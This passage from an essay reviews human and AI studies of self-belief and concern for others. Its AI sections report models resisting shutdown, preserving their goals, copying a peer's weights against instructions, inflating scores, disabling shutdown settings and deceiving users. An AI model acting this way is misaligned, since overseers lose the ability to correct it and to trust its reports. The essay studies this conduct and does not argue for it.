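Some people reach a similar view by believing that everything is fundamentally one. In *Psychological and Interpersonal Implications of Believing that Everything is One*, Diebels (2016) surveyed 294 people, about half of whom held this belief. Those who believed it more strongly cared more about the welfare of all people and of nature (a correlation of 0.41), but they were no less self-absorbed and no less inclined to put their own interests first.

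Diebels also asked both groups what they would do with money. If they earned $50,000 a year, believers would give an average of $1,890 to charity and non-believers $1,697, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they received $50,000 unexpectedly, believers would give away 15% and non-believers 8%. This difference narrowly missed the survey's threshold for a reliable result, and it is easier to be generous with imaginary money than with real money. Other research on oneness doesn't deal with generosity. For example, German surveys by Laura Marie Edinger-Schons measured how satisfied believers were with their own lives (reported by Medical Xpress, 2019).

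In *Unity in diversity*, Bilgen, Zagefka and Bjornsdottir (2024) tried to produce a feeling of oneness. In their first experiment, 165 British students rated their sense of oneness with Syrian refugees. Those who had just been asked about oneness with all humans gave higher ratings (3.4 out of 7, compared with 2.7) but were hardly any more willing to donate.

In a second experiment, 180 students read an article about how closely related all humans are, or a similar one about plants. Afterwards they rated their oneness with refugees and their willingness to give them money, both from 1 to 5:

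| | Read about humans | Read about plants |
|---|---|---|
| Oneness with Syrian refugees | 2.92 | 2.32 |
| Oneness with Ukrainian refugees | 2.92 | 2.46 |
| Willingness to donate to Syrian refugees | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| Willingness to donate to Ukrainian refugees | 3.69 | 3.74 |

The article made students feel closer to refugees but no more willing to help them. Bilgen and colleagues still report an indirect effect on willingness, because the article increased felt oneness and students who felt more oneness were more willing to donate. But compassion may lead students both to feel close to refugees and to want to help them. If so, making students feel closer to refugees needn't make them want to help.

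At the end, the students could click a button to donate, but the buttons were fake, so nobody gave any money. Students who had read about humans were not reliably more likely to click.

One recent study did measure actual help, though it was about mindfulness and not beliefs about the self. *Mindfulness boosts generosity only for group-oriented individuals* (Dolan, 2025) describes how researchers tested whether people who are naturally attentive and non-judgmental help others more. According to PsyPost, they gave 149 American students the chance to stuff envelopes for a local charity and counted the envelopes. The more mindful students helped more only if they already saw themselves as connected to other people. Among students who saw themselves as independent, the more mindful ones helped no more than others and sometimes less. The study didn't try to change how anyone saw themselves, so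 it can't show that feeling connected causes people to help.

### What ethics professors do

An agent might conclude that it ought to help strangers and still not help them. Ethics professors are a useful test case because they spend their careers thinking about what people ought to do. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reviews 18 comparisons of ethicists' behaviour with that of other academics, mostly philosophers with other specialities.

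Some of these studies relied on records or direct observation. The researchers sent professors more than 3,000 emails that seemed to come from students. Ethicists answered 62% of theirs, other philosophers 59% and professors in other fields 58%. At conferences, people in ethics sessions were as likely as people in other philosophy sessions to leave their cups behind. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries, although students may have taken them.

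Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of the measures and found that ethicists behaved badly in 20.8% of about 8,500 observations, compared with 21.1% of about 9,600 for other philosophers. Some of the measures involve minor or debatable norms, such as belonging to the main professional society, and the researchers acknowledge that ethicists might be kinder in ways they didn't measure.

Their survey of 573 professors found a larger gap between opinions and behaviour. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the non-philosophers, a difference that could be due to chance.

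*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) discusses several possible explanations. Ethicists may discover moral truths that have no effect on what they do. Or reflection may make people better at justifying what they were going to do anyway, which could cancel out any improvement. The comparison also assumes that ethicists didn't start out worse than their colleagues and improve to average.

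Hou, Ding and Yu (2022) repeated the survey with academics in mainland China. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, they report few differences between ethicists and the rest, though ethicists had stricter views on eating meat and reported acting on them. The sample may not be typical, because only about 8% of the people contacted replied, 368 in all. Hou and colleagues say that an earlier survey in German-speaking countries also found that ethicists behaved no better in general but reported eating less meat.

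So reflection may sometimes change behaviour, perhaps when it leads to a definite rule that is fairly easy to follow, such as "Don't order the beef". "Give strangers the same weight as yourself" would be harder to follow because it would affect nearly everything a person did.

### From people to other agents

If doubting the self made even some people more generous, then an agent can respond that way. If the monastics really would keep the medicine, then an agent can deny the self without becoming generous. To learn what *any* intelligent agent would do, we would also need to know how much these results depend on being human.

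The monastics may have failed to act on their doctrine because of an evolved fear of death. A machine might have no such fear, and its beliefs about itself might affect its decisions more directly than ours do. In that case we could learn little about machines from the medicine study, and an egoistic machine that stopped believing in a lasting self might stop favouring its own future.

But the people who gave money to Save the Children almost certainly cared about hungry children before they read anything about personal change, because humans are a social species and other people had brought them up. An experimenter can weaken someone's belief in a lasting self with a page of text, but can't remove their concern for others to see what effect the text would have without it.

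## What AI systems show about goals, identity and concern for others

Researchers can train a language model to describe itself in a new way, or alter how it processes information about itself and others, and then see whether its choices change. This comes much closer to changing only beliefs about the self than anything researchers can do with people.

None of these models is superintelligent. When researchers say a model prefers something, they usually mean only that the model tends to choose it, whether or not it feels anything.

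### Coherent preferences and what they contain

Petersen expects a capable agent to fit its goals together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for signs of this in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and made the models choose between them two at a time. They showed each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first. Then they looked for a set of scores that would predict the choices:

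P(choosing *x* over *y*) = Φ[ (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²) ]

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is the variance of that score, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If a parrot has an average score of 2 and a kayak has an average of 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

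Scores can predict a model's choices well only if those choices are fairly consistent. The scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. Larger models also had fewer cycles, such as choosing a parrot over a kayak, a kayak over a bicycle, and a bicycle over a parrot. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, but this didn't make them impartial. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The researchers note that the same model might deny these preferences if asked directly.

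They worked out these exchange rates by fitting a curve to the value a model places on *N* lives:

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

On this curve, going from one life to ten adds as much value as going from ten to a hundred. Each extra person counts for less, even if everyone comes from the same country. An agent that gave everyone equal weight would value the hundredth life as much as the first.

Some of the preferences were more reassuring. More capable models increasingly disfavoured outcomes in which an AI gained power by physical force. But coherent preferences don't guarantee that aversion, because a paperclip maximiser that always chose the outcome with more paperclips would also never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

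*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic test with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The paper reports that the fitted scores correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices that the researchers had held back. It also argues that there is a gap between these preferences and how models behave.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a harder test, which varied the statements step by step. For example, a model that would rather lose $100 than break a finger should also rather lose $100 than break a leg. The researchers built 100 ordered series of related statements and compared each statement with 30 fixed ones, 20 times each. The models were less coherent than earlier work had suggested, and reasoning seemed to matter more for coherence than model size did. The result about reasoning is mildly encouraging for Petersen, whose argument depends on agents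 that reason about their goals.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, because it is easy to state a preference when nothing depends on it. More capable models again had more coherent preferences. The models tended to choose questions where they could be very helpful and to avoid those where an answer might cause harm. They also favoured questions from people who sounded distressed.

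That looks like concern for others, but the models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of the effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Yet someone who asks whether their business plan is hopeless may badly need an honest answer. All 20 models also tended to avoid questions asking for an ethical judgment.

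### Protecting the goals they have

Petersen's third step depends on an agent keeping its goals stable over time. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to these futures, especially when the reversal affected a strong preference. This doesn't show that they would act to prevent the change.

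In October 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research reported a more direct example. A model called GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how what it did in training would affect later models. It seemed to be trying to preserve goals that it thought its developers wanted.

This resembles two parts of Petersen's argument, since the model's reasoning was about its successors and its designers' intentions. But Apollo warned that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals.

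### What a model takes itself to be

If an agent's concern depends on where it draws the boundary of the self, moving that boundary should change what it protects. Hao and Ho (2026) tested this in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* on five open models: gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it. They trained separate versions of each model to give different answers about what it was.

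Each version learned from 1,200 short exchanges. One learned that it was its weights and would end when those numbers no longer existed anywhere. Another learned that it was a single running process. The training text contained no desires, value judgments or statements about what a model should do. Hao and Ho had another AI model check this.

They then presented each version with proposals from a maintainer. One was to delete every copy of the model's weights and use different weights that would do the job equally well. Another was to end the running process and let a new one take over.

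| What the model learned that it was | Change in how often it rejected a proposal to end that thing | How often it said an identical copy was itself |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 percentage points | 70% |
| One running process | +52 | 0% |
| Its whole family of models | +27 | 39% |
| Its goal | +8 | 80% |
| Its preferences | +24 | 83% |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, a version became less likely to reject a proposal that would end something it hadn't learned to identify with, so the models didn't simply become more protective of everything.

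The effects also depended on whether a copy would survive. Models that identified with their weights approved 74% of proposals to shut them down and replace them with an identical copy, but only 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model. The untrained models approved 47% and 58%, respectively. When Hao and Ho gave models control over a successor, those that could regard a copy as themselves tended to build the successor as a continuation of themselves.

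This is some of the best evidence that a belief about identity can change what an agent chooses, at least in written scenarios. But the training seems to have redirected an existing concern for self-preservation. The 1,200 exchanges contained no claim that ending was bad, so the models presumably learned that earlier, perhaps from all the human writing in which people try not to die. A system without that concern might learn what it was and not mind ending.

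The five accounts of the self can't all be true of the same model, yet each changed its behaviour. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) similarly argues of earlier experiments that a model can adopt a boundary without this showing that the boundary is real. Petersen's superintelligence is supposed to discover that no sharp line separates it from others, but these models accepted whichever line their trainers drew. A trainer could teach a superintelligence to draw that line very narrowly.

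None of the boundaries included people either, so a model could protect everything it identified with and still not help the fisherman. A closer test would be to teach a model that it is every conscious being, again without saying what it should want, and check whether it becomes less willing to harm people.

### Models that protect one another

Some models protect other AIs without any special training about identity. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) studied eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, a company will soon close a server and asks a model to move only the files updated in 2025 or later. An older file contains another AI agent's weights, which the company will delete if the model follows its instructions.

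Models sometimes copied the other agent's weights to safety anyway. In other scenarios, they inflated the other agent's score so that it would pass a test, or changed a setting so that the company couldn't shut it down. All eight models did at least some of this, although nobody had asked them to protect anyone. They did so more often, at rates of up to 99%, when the other agent had a record of cooperating with them.

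Hendrycks sees this as a sign of extended self-interest, in which a model cares about systems that share its traits. This is plausible because the two agents normally belonged to the same model family, according to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team. A Gemini agent, for example, would be protecting another Gemini agent.

But *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a LessWrong post describing a replication, gives a reason to doubt this explanation. The researchers replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and kept everything else the same. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how far the models went to protect the human or the AI. If the models were protecting extensions of themselves, we would expect them to do more for the AI.

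That is partly good news for people, because it suggests that models don't reserve their loyalty for other machines. But the models weren't impartial. They did more for colleagues who had cooperated with them, and they deceived the people who had asked for an accurate report. Similarly, a teacher who raises a favourite student's marks may care about that student but is unfair to everyone else.

The replication also found that larger models in the Qwen3.5 family, which ranged from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, were generally less protective, though the decline was uneven. Asking models to reason for longer made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to save another agent's weights, but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less likely to.

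If intelligence and reflection reliably produced concern for others, we might expect a clearer pattern. The lack of one is only weak evidence against convergence, because larger models may simply be better at following safety training or at noticing that they are being tested.

### Making self and other overlap

In November 2025, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever suggested that an AI could develop empathy if it modelled others with the same circuitry it uses to model itself. A capable system might reuse this circuitry because doing so is efficient, without first accepting an argument about what selves are.

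But understanding people in this way needn't make an AI care about them, any more than it does a good interrogator.

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to produce this kind of overlap directly. In their main scenario, a model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another contains an expensive one, which both the model and Bob want to steal. Bob asks where the expensive object is. If the model sends him to the wrong room, the researchers count that as deception.

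To train the model, they gave it pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they were about the model or about Bob. In one prompt, the model wanted to steal something and had to recommend a room to itself. In the other, Bob wanted to steal it and the model had to recommend a room to him. The training reduced the difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts:

Loss = average of (A<sub>self</sub> − A<sub>other</sub>)²

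Each A is a list of numbers recording the activity at one point inside the model. If each list had only two numbers, 3 and 5 for the first prompt and 1 and 5 for the second, the squared differences would be 4 and 0, and the loss would be their average, 2. Training reduces the loss towards zero.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | After training | After training, in a new "treasure hunt" story |
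|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

Before training, all three models deceived the other character almost every time in the treasure hunt. Asking the models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect in the main scenario. Training reduced deception much more, and in the two larger models the improvement carried over to the new story. Carauleanu and colleagues report a similar improvement in a simple game where one agent could lead another into a trap.

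When the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, the two smaller models still always identified where Bob thought it was, and the largest did so 95% of the time. This suggests that a system can treat itself and someone else more alike while still telling them apart.

It is less clear that the models cared about Bob. In the story, the model loses something it wants by being honest, so the result does suggest less selfish behaviour. But the model may just have learned to answer Bob's question as if it had asked the question itself, in which case it would name the right room. Honesty here also helps a burglar. We would learn more about concern if the model had to give something up to keep Bob from getting hurt.

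The researchers also produced the overlap by adjusting the model's internal activity. Their results suggest a way to design a more honest machine, but don't show that a machine would become honest by thinking about the boundary between itself and others.

*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (Laukkonen et al., 2025) proposes giving AI a Buddhist understanding of the self. Its four principles are mindfulness (watching one's own thinking), emptiness (holding goals and beliefs loosely), non-duality (no longer seeing oneself as fundamentally separate from others) and boundless care (trying to relieve everyone's suffering).

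They give the example of a climber so determined to reach the top of Everest that he steps over an injured person. They argue that he would find it harder to carry on if he were fully aware of that person's suffering. They suggest building the principles into an AI's design, writing them into the rules it learns from, or rewarding it when its reasoning reflects them.

Laukkonen and colleagues include boundless care alongside non-duality to turn openness into active kindness, and they acknowledge that contemplative insight doesn't guarantee moral behaviour. This fits Harris's criticism of Śāntideva, that an agent could stop favouring itself and become equally indifferent to everyone. If a model behaved well after learning all four principles, the instruction to care might be the main reason. Researchers could check by teaching some models non-duality without boundless care.

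### Where the good behaviour comes from

If a language model is kind, we can't conclude that its intelligence made it so, because language models pick up values from human writing and their developers then train them to behave well. Similarly, when a child whose parents taught her to share offers a friend half her lunch, we learn little about whether she would have shared without being taught.

Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) gives two explanations for why some models protect other agents. The models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty and survival from their training data, or they may have learned not to cause harm and applied that lesson to deleting another AI. Neither explanation requires a model to have noticed anything about the boundary between itself and others.

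The evidence about bad behaviour has the same problem. GPT-4o values people from different countries unequally, but this may also have come from its training data, so it doesn't show that intelligence makes agents partial.

Even agreement between models is hard to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences. The models may have been discovering the same truths about value, but the researchers suspect that their preferences are similar because they were trained on much of the same text.

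Wang and colleagues argue that some preferences in AI models aren't easily explained by what developers reward. For example, models tended to choose questions that let them write the kind of text they produce when they can write freely. But these preferences could still come from the text the models learned to predict.

Training can also improve behaviour in situations it doesn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on examples much like the test also improved scores on that test, but it didn't improve the results of separate audits.

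This supports the idea that a machine with some ethical understanding can apply it in unfamiliar situations. But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations.

Testing whether intelligence alone leads to concern for others would require a very capable system that had never learned to value other people. AlphaZero shows no concern for its opponents, but playing chess could not have taught it that an opponent can suffer. A system that learned about suffering from human writing would also have learned that people think suffering matters.
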